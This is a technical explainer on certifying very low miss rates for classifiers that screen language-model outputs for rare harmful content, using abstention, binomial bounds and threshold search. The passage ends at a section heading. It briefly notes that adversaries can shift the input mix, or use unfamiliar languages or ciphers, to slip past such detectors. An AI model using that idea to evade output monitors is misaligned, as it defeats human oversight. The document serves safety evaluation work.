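# Abstention and selective prediction for certifying very low error rates in detectors of rare outputs

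## What a very low error rate means for a detector of rare outputs

A detector of rare outputs is a classifier that reads what another system produces and picks out the few items of one unwanted kind. For example, it might look for replies from a language model that would help somebody commit a violent crime. Radiologists face the same statistical problem when they look for cancer in mostly healthy mammograms, as do chemists when they look for a few active compounds in a large library. Operators, customers or regulators may want proof that such a detector misses almost nothing. This is hard to prove because misses can only be found by testing the detector on outputs that are actually harmful, and those are rare.

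One response is to let the detector abstain on doubtful cases, send those cases to review, and certify the error rate only on the rest. How useful this guarantee is depends on which error rate it covers and how many labelled examples support it.

### Passing, flagging and abstaining

The detector gives every output a score, and a higher score means the output is more likely to be harmful. In the simplest design, the detector flags any output that scores at or above a single threshold and passes the rest as safe. Flagging an output usually means blocking it.

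A detector that can abstain needs two thresholds. It passes outputs that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. Outputs in between go to a human reviewer or a stronger model, or trigger a safe default such as withholding the reply. Lowering the lower threshold lets fewer harmful outputs through but sends more outputs to review.

Research on language models also uses "abstention" to mean a model's refusal to answer a query, which is how *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines it. A detector is applied after the language model has answered, to determine whether the answer is harmful.

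### Four error rates

Suppose that a system produces one million outputs a day and that 1 in 10,000 of them is harmful. That share is the prevalence. On an average day there are 100 harmful outputs and 999,900 harmless ones. A detector with a single threshold passes 10 of the harmful outputs and flags 9,999 of the harmless ones. Four different rates describe its mistakes:

- The miss rate is the share of harmful outputs that the detector passes: 10 of 100, or 10%.
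- The undetected harm rate is the share of all outputs that are harmful and get through: 10 in a million, or 0.001%. It equals the prevalence times the miss rate.
- The harmful share among passed outputs is 10 of 989,911, or about 0.00101%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that the detector flags: 9,999 of 999,900, or 1%.

The table sets this detector beside one that passes everything and one with a lower threshold, which catches more and raises more false alarms.

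| Detector | Miss rate | Undetected harm rate | Harmful share among passed | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 100% (100 a day) | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Single threshold, as above | 10% (10 a day) | 0.001% | 0.00101% | 1% (9,999 a day) |
| Lower threshold | 1% (1 a day) | 0.0001% | 0.000105% | 5% (49,995 a day) |

The detector that passes everything is right about 99.99% of outputs. Its operator could truthfully promise that fewer than 1 output in 1,000 is an undetected harm, even though the detector catches nothing. The undetected harm rate is therefore useful for judging a detector only when compared with the prevalence of harmful outputs. It is still the right measure of how much harm reaches the public, but it depends on what users ask for. If they ask for harmful things ten times as often, in the same ways as before, the undetected harm rate rises tenfold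 while the miss rate stays the same.

The harmful share among passed outputs is close to the undetected harm rate when the detector passes nearly everything, but well above it when the detector holds back a large fraction of outputs. A detector that missed the same 10 harmful outputs but flagged half of the harmless ones would have a harmful share among passed outputs of 0.002%, twice its undetected harm rate.

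False alarms far outnumber correct flags because harmless outputs are so common. The single-threshold detector flags 10,089 outputs a day, and only 90 of them, fewer than 1 in 100, are harmful. *The First Positive* works through a more extreme case, a test for a condition with a prevalence of 1 in 250,000. One false positive per 13,000 healthy people is enough to lower the share of positive results that are true from 100% to 4.9%. Cutting the test's sensitivity (the share of real cases it finds) from 100% to 90% then lowers that figure only to 4.5%. An operator who checks how many flags are correct therefore learns about false alarms but almost nothing about misses.

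### Coverage and selective risk

Work on classifiers that may decline to answer goes back at least to 1970, under the name "reject option". El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the term selective classification and described the subject as a trade of coverage for accuracy. The definitions now in common use appear in Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. A selective classifier is a pair (f, g): f assigns a class, and g(x) is 1 if the classifier decides case x and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is the expected value of g, that is, the share of all cases that the classifier decides. Selective risk is the expected loss on decided cases divided by the coverage; if every error counts as 1, it is the error rate among the decided cases. (Statisticians also speak of the "coverage" of a confidence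 interval, meaning the probability that the interval contains the true value. That is a separate idea.)

In Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, the classifier makes a prediction only when a confidence measure exceeds a single threshold. If a detector's score is a probability of harm, confidence is high near both 0 and 1, so requiring 95% confidence means passing outputs that score below 0.05 and flagging those that score above 0.95. Someone who worries more about misses than false alarms will want to set these two cutoffs separately.

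Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, list three ways to define a good selective classifier: set a maximum selective risk and maximise coverage, set a minimum coverage and minimise risk, or assign a penalty to each abstention and minimise the total penalty. Certification fits the first. Geifman and El-Yaniv also prefer it, because sensible penalties are hard to specify; their example is the penalty for a self-driving system handing control back to its driver.

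Take the million outputs again, now with two thresholds:

| Decision | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 2 | 978,998 | 979,000 |
| Flag | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |
| Abstain | 38 | 19,962 | 20,000 |

At 98% coverage, the detector makes 942 errors on 980,000 decided cases, a selective risk of just under 0.1%. All but two are false alarms. Missing ten times as many harmful outputs would barely change the selective risk, and a detector that passed everything would have a lower one, 0.01%. A ceiling on selective risk therefore gives no protection against misses when the class is rare. A class-conditional guarantee does, because it limits the error rate within the harmful class by itself.

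Even among harmful outputs, the error rate depends on whether abstentions count in the denominator. The detector passes 2 of all 100 harmful outputs, a miss rate of 2%. It decides only 62 of them, so its error rate on decided harmful outputs is 2 in 62, or 3.2%. Abstaining on more harmful outputs can lower the first rate while raising the second.

### Overlapping classes and unfamiliar cases

A detector may have reason to abstain because the evidence fits both classes (ambiguity rejection) or because the case is unlike anything in its training data (novelty rejection). The distinction matters in practice because more training data would resolve only some of a detector's doubtful cases.

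Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace ambiguity to two causes. The first is that the features may not determine the class, because positive and negative examples overlap in one region. This can happen when the input lacks a relevant fact. For example, a nurse and a poisoner may ask about the lethal dose of a medicine in the same words. The second is that the classifier's form may be too simple, such as a straight line where the true boundary is curved. More training examples fix neither problem. Ruggieri and Pugnana use "ambiguity" only for inherent randomness. They treat a badly chosen model as a separate problem that calls for passing the case to a different model.

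Novelty has other causes. Hendrickx and colleagues list gaps in the training set, inputs an attacker built to mislead, outliers such as readings from a broken sensor, and drift in the data over time. A harmful reply in a language or cipher absent from training would be novel in this sense, and new labelled examples do help with such cases.

The two kinds of abstention also need different mechanisms. A band between two thresholds catches ambiguous inputs, since overlapping classes tend to produce middling scores. An unfamiliar input can receive any score, including one so low that the detector passes it with apparent confidence, so catching it requires a check on the input itself. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a stand-alone rejector that compares each input with the training data and passes only familiar ones to the classifier. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a medical system of this kind, which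 withholds predictions for patients younger than any it was trained on. A detector of rare outputs particularly needs such a check because it is trained on few harmful examples, which leaves much of the harmful class unfamiliar.

### The miss rate once reviewers are included

Referring a harmful output does not stop it. Ruggieri and Pugnana write the total risk of a system that defers to a human expert as a sum, the machine's loss on the cases it keeps plus the human's loss on the cases it hands over. Applied to the harmful class alone, the sum gives the system miss rate:

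system miss rate = m + r × h

Here m is the share of harmful outputs that the detector passes, r is the share that it refers to a reviewer, and h is the share of referred harmful outputs that the reviewer lets through. The formula applies when flagged outputs stay blocked. If reviewers can also release flagged outputs, the formula needs another term for the harmful ones they release by mistake.

In the two-threshold example, m is 2% and r is 38%. If reviewers miss one in five of the harmful outputs they see, the system miss rate is 2% + 38% × 20%, or 9.6%. The same detector with a single threshold inside the referral band missed 10%. Having reviewers read 20,000 outputs a day therefore lowers the miss rate by only 0.4 percentage points, although it cuts the detector's own false alarms from 9,999 to 940. To lower the system miss rate to 5%, the reviewers would have to miss fewer than 8% of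 the harmful outputs in a queue where about 1 item in 526 is harmful.

In the extreme case, a detector that refers everything to reviewers has a miss rate of zero, and the system's miss rate equals the reviewers' miss rate, h. A certificate that covers only decided cases is therefore little evidence of the whole system's safety until somebody measures h. The cleanest way to measure it is to send known harmful examples through the entire process, without telling the reviewers, and count how many come out as safe.

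### The exact binomial bound

A certificate is a statement that an error rate is at most α, issued by a procedure that is wrong with probability at most δ. This probability is over the draw of the calibration set, which consists of labelled cases that the developers kept out of training to set or test the threshold. "95% confidence" means δ = 0.05, so if the procedure were repeated many times with fresh cases, it would issue a false statement in at most 5% of the repetitions.

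Fix the detector and its thresholds, and draw n harmful examples independently. The detector misses each with the same unknown probability p, so the number of misses X follows a binomial distribution. Suppose that x misses occur. The upper limit on p is the value at which a count this low would have had probability exactly δ:

Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) = δ, summed over k = 0, 1, …, x

The left side shrinks as p grows, so under any larger miss rate a result this good would have been less likely than δ. The limit falls below the true rate p with probability under δ. This happens only when the count x is so low that, at rate p, the probability of x or fewer misses is under δ. These counts run from zero up to some largest one, x*, so the chance of drawing any of them is the probability of x* or fewer misses, which is under δ by the definition of x*.

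In *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, Thulin (2013) gives this as the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, named after the statisticians who introduced the interval in 1934. Geifman and El-Yaniv use the same equation and call its solution the tightest possible numerical bound for a single classifier tested on a labelled sample. Software computes the bound as the 1 − δ quantile of the beta distribution Beta(x + 1, n − x). *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives the two-sided version, which replaces δ with δ/2 to split the error probability between an upper and a lower limit. A certificate needs only the upper limit, so it can use the one-sided version, which gives a tighter limit for the same δ.

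With no misses the equation collapses to (1 − p)^n = δ, and the upper limit is 1 − δ^(1/n). Setting the limit at α and solving for n gives the smallest clean sample that will do:

n = ln δ / ln(1 − α), rounded up

Certifying a lower error rate at 95% confidence requires proportionally more harmful outputs. The last column shows how many randomly chosen outputs would contain that many harmful ones on average if 1 in 10,000 outputs is harmful.

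| Miss rate to certify | Harmful examples needed, none missed | Random outputs to label |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 3 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 30 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 300 million |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 | 30 billion |

When α is small, ln(1 − α) is very nearly −α. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, so seeing no events in n trials puts the upper 95% limit at about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" for samples above 30 to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths has shown only that the death rate is probably below 3%. The full formula works at any confidence level, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends using this flexibility in early safety trials. The 3 becomes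 4.6 at 99% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%.

Certifying a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence takes 299 harmful examples if the detector misses none, 473 if it misses one, and 628 if it misses two. The tester has to fix the sample size and the permitted number of misses beforehand, because adding examples after each failure until the detector passes would void the guarantee. Even a detector that meets the 1% limit can fail the test. One that truly misses 0.5% of harmful outputs has a 22% chance of getting through 299 examples without a miss, and one that misses 0.1% has a 74% chance. To have a good chance of certifying 1% with the smallest possible sample, a detector therefore needs a true miss rate several times lower than 1%.

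### Harmful examples, not outputs

The trials in the derivation are harmful outputs, because only they can become misses. Labelling 2,995 random outputs and finding no undetected harm among them certifies only an undetected harm rate of at most 0.1%, which is ten times the prevalence in the running example. A detector that passes everything would get the same certificate about three times in four, whenever the sample happened to contain nothing harmful. The certificate would be true, because that detector's undetected harm rate equals the prevalence, which is below 0.1%.

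Random sampling can certify a useful bound if the sample is large enough. At this prevalence, an undetected harm rate of 1 in 100,000 corresponds to a miss rate of 10%. Certifying the harm rate directly takes about 300,000 labelled outputs with no undetected harm among them. Certifying the miss rate takes 29 harmful examples, all caught by the detector, but finding 29 by random sampling means labelling about 290,000 outputs, so both methods take about the same amount of work. The only way to reduce the labelling is to get harmful examples from an easier source, such as past incidents, user reports or examples that testers write.

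The outputs a detector flags cannot be used to estimate its miss rate. Every harmful output among them is one the detector caught, so the observed miss rate would be zero whatever the true rate was.

### Objections to the bound

Thulin notes that the exact Clopper–Pearson limits contain p at least as often as stated, whatever the value of p, but often noticeably more often, so many statisticians consider them too cautious. Approximate intervals are shorter on average, but for some values of p they contain it less often than stated. The textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error, fails badly when there are no misses, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to the single value zero. A certificate has to hold in the worst case, so the caution of exact intervals suits its purpose, and Thulin reports that some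 regulators insist on them.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a deliberately pessimistic upper limit may backfire when someone later uses it as an estimate in another calculation. In drug safety, for example, regulatory guidance applies the rule of three to side effects that never appeared in trials and were discovered only after the drug went on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, this can overstate how often these effects occur. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* proposes a Bayesian remedy, which is to express existing beliefs about the rate as a prior distribution and report the whole updated distribution.

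That is good advice for estimating expected harm, but it suits certification less well because the result can depend heavily on the prior when the data contain no misses. After 299 harmful examples without a miss, a prior that treats all miss rates as equally likely gives an upper 95% limit of about 1%, in line with the exact bound. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice meant to express ignorance, gives about 0.64%. A developer and a regulator who use different priors would therefore certify different limits from the same data.

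### Independent draws from the distribution met in use

The derivation also assumes that each example is an independent draw from the harmful outputs the detector will meet in use, that each label is correct, and that the thresholds were fixed before anyone looked at the results. If the thresholds are chosen using the same examples, the derivation needs a correction.

Text samples can easily violate the independence assumption. Three hundred rewordings of ten prompts may carry hardly more information than the ten prompts alone, since a detector that misses one wording will tend to miss similar ones. Treating them as 300 independent trials in the binomial formula would then give an upper limit on the error rate that is far too low.

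Distribution shift, a difference between the calibration cases and the cases met in use, can raise the miss rate by changing the mix of harms. Suppose that a detector catches every harmful output of one kind and misses 20% of another, and that the second kind makes up 2% of the harmful outputs in the calibration set. The miss rate on that mix is 0.4%, and a large enough sample will certify it as below 1%. If users then turn to the second kind until it makes up half of all harmful outputs, the miss rate rises to 10%. People trying to evade the detector have a strong incentive to cause this shift, because they succeed only with the outputs it misses.

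## An image classifier and a language model held to a chosen error rate by abstaining

The exact binomial bound tests a threshold that the developer has already chosen. The developer can choose it by minimising a weighted sum of errors and abstentions, or by maximising coverage at a fixed error rate.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow took the first route in 1957, in work on character recognition, and returned to it in 1970. Suppose a wrong decision has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of c. If the most likely class has probability p, choosing it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so abstaining is better when 1 − p exceeds c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the general rule, which is to abstain when the largest class probability is at most 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-class example with c = 0.2, where the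 classifier decides "positive" above a probability of 0.8, decides "negative" below 0.2, and abstains in between.

A harm detector needs separate penalties for its two kinds of error. If a review has a penalty of 1, a miss 1,000 and a false alarm 5, then passing an output with probability p of harm has an expected penalty of 1,000p, and flagging it has an expected penalty of 5(1 − p). The detector should therefore pass outputs with p below 0.001, flag those with p above 0.8 and send the rest to review.

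*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only when the class probabilities are exact, which they never are in practice. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* partly answers this objection by requiring only that the classifier put the probability on the correct side of a cutoff. This helps with a cutoff of 0.8 but much less with one of 0.001, because telling a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm from a 1 in 500 chance takes thousands of labelled cases with similar scores.

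Each additional abstention also removes fewer errors as the target error rate falls. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates Chow's 1970 result that the slope of the trade-off between errors and rejections equals the rejection threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, ten more abstentions remove about three errors, while at 0.001 it takes about 1,000 more abstentions to remove one.

### Selection with guaranteed risk

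Chow's rule minimises expected loss but sets no limit on the error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), does set one. It takes a trained classifier, a target error rate, an allowed probability δ that the guarantee fails, and m labelled cases. From here on, scores measure confidence, so a higher score means that the classifier is more likely to be right.

1. Sort the labelled cases by score.
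2. Take the score of the middle case as a trial threshold, accept every case that scores at least as high, and count the errors among them.
3. Compute the exact binomial upper limit on the error rate of accepted cases, with δ/k in place of δ. Here k is log₂ m rounded up, the number of thresholds that the search will try.
4. If the limit is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more cases; otherwise raise it. Repeat with the middle of the remaining range until the search has tried k thresholds.

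Because δ is divided by k, each of the k limits computed during the search has at most a δ/k chance of falling below the true error rate, so the chance that any of them does is at most δ. With 25,000 cases, k is 15. The algorithm returns the last threshold it tried and the limit for that threshold. The user has to check that limit, because it can be far from the target if the ranking is bad enough.

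The score can be anything that ranks cases. A poor score reduces coverage but does not invalidate the limit. Geifman and El-Yaniv mostly used the largest output of the network's final layer. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this score did better than a more elaborate one based on repeated runs with parts of the network switched off. At 60% coverage, the error rate was about 10% with the simpler score and more than 20% with the other.

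Their best-known result used ResNet-50, then a standard image network. They counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's five best guesses, set a target error rate of 2% with δ = 0.001, and ran the search on about 25,000 ImageNet images. On a similar number of fresh images, the classifier answered 59.4% and got 1.89% of those wrong. They called a guaranteed 2% error rate on this task unprecedented. Image networks have improved much since 2017, but the algorithm is still in use. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies it to identifying molecules from mass spectra.

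Coverage depended heavily on how hard the task was. When only the network's first guess counted, it classified 25.9% of test images at the same 2% target. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, a different network met a 1% target while classifying 78.6%. At the ImageNet settings, certifying a 0.1% limit would require at least 9,611 accepted images with no errors. A rare class requires separate control of false positives and false negatives, which Geifman and El-Yaniv left to later work.

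### Paying for the search

If a developer skips the bound and takes the most permissive threshold whose observed error rate meets the target, the true error rate will exceed the target about half the time. Choosing among many thresholds makes this more likely, because it favors thresholds whose observed error rate is low by chance.

Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, measured how often this fails for "typed decision models", which take a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option. The models decided alone when their confidence passed a threshold and otherwise abstained. Thresholds chosen by observed error broke the promised accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations, each with thousands of redrawn calibration samples. Thresholds chosen by Learn then Test, which tests each threshold as a hypothesis with a finite-sample bound, broke it in none.

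The correction needed depends on how the search works. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct only for the k thresholds their search visits. Their proof sketch treats each of these as fixed, although every threshold after the first depends on the errors counted so far. This dependence does not raise the risk of approving a bad threshold if the thresholds come from a grid fixed beforehand and the true error rate falls steadily as the threshold rises. If the search wrongly rejects a good threshold, it moves on to stricter ones, which are also good, so only one path of at most k thresholds can lead to a false approval. When the error rate might not fall steadily, the safe choice is to correct for every threshold the search could have visited.

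*ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, does this for 315 rules fixed before anyone looked at the calibration labels. It tests each rule at δ = 0.05/315, or about 0.00016. Certifying a 0.1% error rate with no observed errors takes 8,744 accepted cases with this correction and 2,995 without it. The increase is only about threefold because the sample size depends on the logarithm of δ.

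The thresholds may also come from the calibration scores. *Certified by Abstention* (2026), which concerns programs that check a language model's reasoning, proves that the exact bound still applies if the count excludes the case that sets the threshold. If the threshold is the hundredth-highest score, for example, the 99 cases above it behave like independent draws from the region above that score. The correction still has to cover every rank the developer might have picked.

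Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ. The developer puts the thresholds in order, usually strictest first, tests each at the full δ and stops at the first failure. A threshold is bad if its true error rate is above the target. No bad threshold can be approved unless the first bad one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. The chance of approving any bad threshold is therefore at most δ, however many thresholds there are and whether or not the error rate falls steadily as they get stricter.

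The scan can stop at its first step because the strictest thresholds accept few cases, and a small sample fails the test even when it contains no errors. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) describes a system that suppresses alarms in intensive care. In 15 of 18 runs, its strictest threshold suppressed no alarms, which put the upper limit at 100% and would have ended the scan immediately. An earlier version that used such a scan certified none of 45 combinations of data split and error budget. A developer can avoid this by starting the scan at the first threshold that accepts enough cases to pass if none are errors, such as 2,995 for a 0.1% limit. The guarantee still holds because this choice uses only the scores, not the labels.

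### Why real classifiers abstain more than an ideal ranking would

A threshold can only cut the cases in the order of their scores, however well a developer searches for it. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare real classifiers with an ideal one that makes the same errors but ranks them all below its correct answers. If a classifier is right on a fraction *a* of all cases, the ideal ranking has perfect accuracy at any coverage *c* up to *a*, and accuracy *a/c* beyond that. The selective classification gap is the ideal accuracy minus the real accuracy at the same coverage.

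In the 2017 ImageNet results, ResNet-50's ranking of its answers reached a 2% error rate at about 59% coverage. An ideal ranking of the same answers would have reached it at 90.7% coverage or higher. This bound follows from the result at 94.8% coverage, where ResNet-50 was wrong on 6.29% of the test images it answered. Even if it was wrong on every remaining image, its overall accuracy was at least 88.9%, and 0.889/0.98 is 90.7%.

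Rabanser and Papernot show that the gap is at most the sum of five terms:

- Bayes noise, from cases whose inputs do not settle the right answer.
- Approximation error, from a model too simple for the task.
- Ranking error, from confidence scores that do not follow the true chance of being right.
- Statistical noise, from a finite test set.
- A remainder for imperfect training and distribution shift.

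The terms interact because a larger model often both fits better and ranks better, so the sum cannot separate the causes of a measured gap.

The ranking term explains why calibrating the scores, so that predictions made with 0.9 confidence are right nine times in ten, does little to reduce abstentions. An adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order doesn't change which cases are accepted at each coverage. Rabanser and Papernot tested this with three networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant, brought confidence closer to accuracy but barely changed the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it reordered the cases. With only two classes, as in a harm detector, temperature scaling cannot change the order. A developer who wants fewer abstentions would do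 better to average several detectors, or to train a second model that predicts the first one's errors.

The gap also widened under distribution shift, both on artificially corrupted images and on tissue images from a hospital outside the training data. These results all count every error equally. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that unequal costs, which are normal for a harm detector, would need a more general version of the ideal curve.

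### The minimum abstention

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives the smallest share of cases on which any method must abstain. Let μ be the error rate with no abstention, α the target and p the coverage. At most αp of all cases can be errors that the classifier decides. At most 1 − p can be errors on which it abstains, since in the extreme every abstention avoids an error. Together these give

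μ ≤ αp + (1 − p)

and, after rearranging,

abstention = 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

A classifier reaches this minimum only if it would have been wrong on every case it abstains on. This is the ideal ranking again, and setting its accuracy a/c equal to 1 − α gives the same formula.

The minimum abstention rate is high when a model is often wrong. A language model with 72 billion parameters had an average loss of 24% when it picked out names in news text. To reduce the average loss to 10% on the texts it answered, it would have to abstain on at least 15.6% of all the texts, whatever score or bound the developer used.

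For a detector of rare outputs, the minimum share to hold back is tiny. In the running example, the harmful share is μ = 0.0001 when everything passes. To lower it to α = 0.00001 among passed outputs, the detector has to hold back at least 0.00009/0.99999 of all outputs, or about 0.00009. That is about 90 outputs in a million, if every one held back is harmful. The single-threshold detector held back 10,089 outputs to come close to this target, about 112 times the minimum.

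The formula therefore rules out very little for rare outputs, and how much the detector has to abstain depends on the quality of the score. Kotte splits abstention above the minimum into a part that depends on how the losses are spread and a part that depends on how well the score orders them. When each decision is either right or wrong, the first part is zero and all of the excess comes from imperfect ordering. If the score is unrelated to the errors, the detector can meet a target below μ only by abstaining on everything.

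### Certificates for language-model answers

Kotte then tried to certify answers from six open-weight language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Eight datasets covered four tasks: picking out names in text, extracting fields into JSON (a format for structured data), answering factual questions and answering multiple-choice exam questions. Kotte used six confidence scores, including self-consistency, which is the share of ten sampled answers that match the model's main answer. Each of the 716 configurations combined one model, dataset, score and target error rate (5%, 10%, 15% or 20%). Kotte calibrated on 60% of each dataset with δ = 0.1, using a fixed-sequence scan.

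Three bounds certified 51, 72 and 80 configurations. The JSON task accounted for 47 of the 51. Its average loss was only 3.3%, and its examples followed templates. On the other datasets the average loss ranged from 33% to 80%, so even a 10% target required abstaining on 26% to 78% of cases.

No certified configuration exceeded its target error rate on the test cases. Over five random splits of the data, one configuration exceeded its target in one split. Thresholds tuned without a guarantee exceeded a 10% target in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings while abstaining on about 85% of cases. The certified configurations abstained on 7.5% of cases on average, but that average leaves out every configuration that was too hard to certify.

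The scan may have led to fewer certificates. Kotte allowed any threshold that accepted at least 20 cases, but with only 20 cases, none of the three bounds can be as low as 20%, even with no errors, so a scan that started with 20 cases would have stopped immediately.

The target error rates were also far too high for a harm detector. The JSON dataset had 360 calibration cases per model. Even with no errors among them and each answer scored as right or wrong, the exact binomial bound could not have certified an error rate below 0.64% at 90% confidence.

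### Four bounds at very low error rates

The choice of bound matters much more at low error rates. With no errors and δ = 0.05, the simplest of the three bounds needs about three times as many cases as the exact binomial bound to certify an error rate of 20%, and about 616 times as many to certify 0.1%.

The simplest bound, Hoeffding's, adds a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate, whether errors are common or absent. The empirical Bernstein bound adds a margin that depends on the observed variance, plus a term of 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)). When there are no errors, the variance is zero and only the last term remains.

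The third bound works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each case that the loss will be below α. Each case multiplies the wealth by 1 + κ(α − loss), where κ is the size of the bet. If the true error rate is α or more, the wealth does not grow on average, and it reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. With δ = 0.05, reaching a wealth of 20 therefore certifies at 95% confidence that the error rate is below α.

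The table applies Kotte's formulas and the exact binomial bound to a sample with no errors, at δ = 0.05.

| Bound | Cases to certify 1% | Cases to certify 0.1% | Cases to certify 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 18,445 | 1,844,440 | 184,443,973 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 862 | 8,609 | 86,075 |
| Betting, with κ at most 0.5 | 602 | 5,994 | 59,918 |
| Exact binomial | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |

Hoeffding's margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so certifying an error rate ten times lower takes a hundred times as many cases. With the other three bounds, it takes about ten times as many.

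The betting bound needs twice as many cases as the exact bound because κ is capped. Without the cap, a bet of 1/(1 − α) would multiply the wealth by 1/(1 − α) after every correct case, so the wealth would reach 1/δ once (1 − α)^n fell to δ, which is the binomial condition. But a single error would then reduce the wealth to zero, which the cap prevents.

The exact binomial bound requires each loss to be 0 or 1. Kotte's JSON and name-finding losses can be fractions, because an answer can get some fields right and others wrong, so they need a more general bound such as Hoeffding's. A detector either catches a harmful output or misses it, so its developer can use the exact bound instead of the looser Hoeffding bound. Kotte also tried the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which uses binomial probabilities but allows fractional losses. It certified 94 configurations, more than any of the other three bounds.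 Over five splits, 6 of its 479 certificates failed on the test cases, well within the permitted 10%.

No single bound was best at every target. At a looser target of 30%, Hoeffding's bound certified 42 of 179 combinations and empirical Bernstein certified 35, because when errors are common, empirical Bernstein's added term loosens the bound more than its use of the variance tightens it.

### Calibrated on one dataset, used on another

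All four bounds assume no distribution shift. Kotte deliberately broke this assumption by setting thresholds on one dataset and applying them to another. For name-finding, the thresholds were set on news text and applied to social media and Wikipedia. For question answering, they were set on trivia and applied to real search queries. The fixed threshold missed a 10% target in 14 of 16 runs, and in the other two the model abstained on nearly everything. One small model calibrated on news had an average loss of 52% on the social-media posts it did not abstain on.

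The models were much worse on the new data, with average losses between 40% and 84%. To meet the target, they would have had to abstain on at least a third of cases in the easiest run and more than four-fifths in the hardest. A threshold set on the old data does not adjust to this change.

Kotte also tried adaptive conformal inference, which moves the threshold after each case according to the observed loss. It also missed the target in 14 of 16 runs, at all seven step sizes. This is weak evidence against adaptive thresholds, because the printed update rule appears to have the wrong sign. It lowers the threshold after an error, which lets more answers through. The results fit that reading. In six runs the rule abstained on 5% of cases or fewer while the average loss was between 48% and 64%, and in two runs it abstained on everything.

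A monitor with full feedback never exceeded the target error rate. It receives the true loss on every case, including abstentions, and keeps an upper limit on the loss at each threshold that stays valid however the data change. It releases an answer only at a threshold whose limit is below the target. In the 16 transfers it found no such threshold, so it met the target by abstaining on essentially every case (100% on average). Where the target was achievable, it released 65% of one model's JSON answers at a 10% target and 97% of the same model's name-finding answers at a 40% target.

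This guarantee requires full feedback. Kotte proves that no method can guarantee the target under arbitrary shift if it receives losses only for the answers it releases, because an adversary could make the first released answer wrong and the method could not detect this beforehand.

Brom found that a much milder shift can also break an accuracy guarantee. A threshold calibrated for 95% accuracy on English requests reached that accuracy in only 8 of 51 other language and regional settings, and ordinary typing mistakes broke a guarantee calibrated on clean text. On newly collected items, methods with a proper bound kept the guaranteed accuracy in four of six cases.

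For a harm detector, full feedback means somebody labels every output, including the ones the detector passes, which is the work it is supposed to save. The monitor also relies on a Hoeffding-type bound, so it would need about 3.8 million labelled cases without an error to certify a 0.1% error rate at a single threshold with 90% confidence.

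## Rare classes in drug screening: separate error limits for each class

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm and Kotte's certificates limit the error rate over all decided cases together. When harm is rare, a detector that always answers "safe" can meet such a limit. Drug screening has the same problem, because the compounds that matter most are usually rare. Recent experiments there measured how high the error rate on the rare class can be when only the overall rate is guaranteed.

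### Prediction sets and abstention

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of labels that contains the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The usual version works as follows, with α as the permitted error rate:

1. For each calibration case, take 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. The result is large when that probability was low.
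2. Sort these n numbers and use the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
3. For a new case, calculate the same number for each possible label, and keep every label whose number is at or below the threshold.

If the new case comes from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the number for its true label is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the sorted order. It is therefore among the first k with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. Researchers call the share of sets that contain the true label "coverage". The term "label coverage" distinguishes it from the share of cases a classifier decides, which is also called coverage.

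With two classes, a set can hold one label, both or neither. A set with one label is a decision. A set with both is an abstention, because the classifier cannot rule out either label at the chosen error rate. In drug screening, the compound then goes to the laboratory. Users normally treat an empty set as an abstention too. A harmful output passes as safe only when its set contains "safe" alone, which leaves out the true label, so the miss rate is at most 1 minus the label coverage of the harmful class.

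### A 90% guarantee on four chemistry datasets

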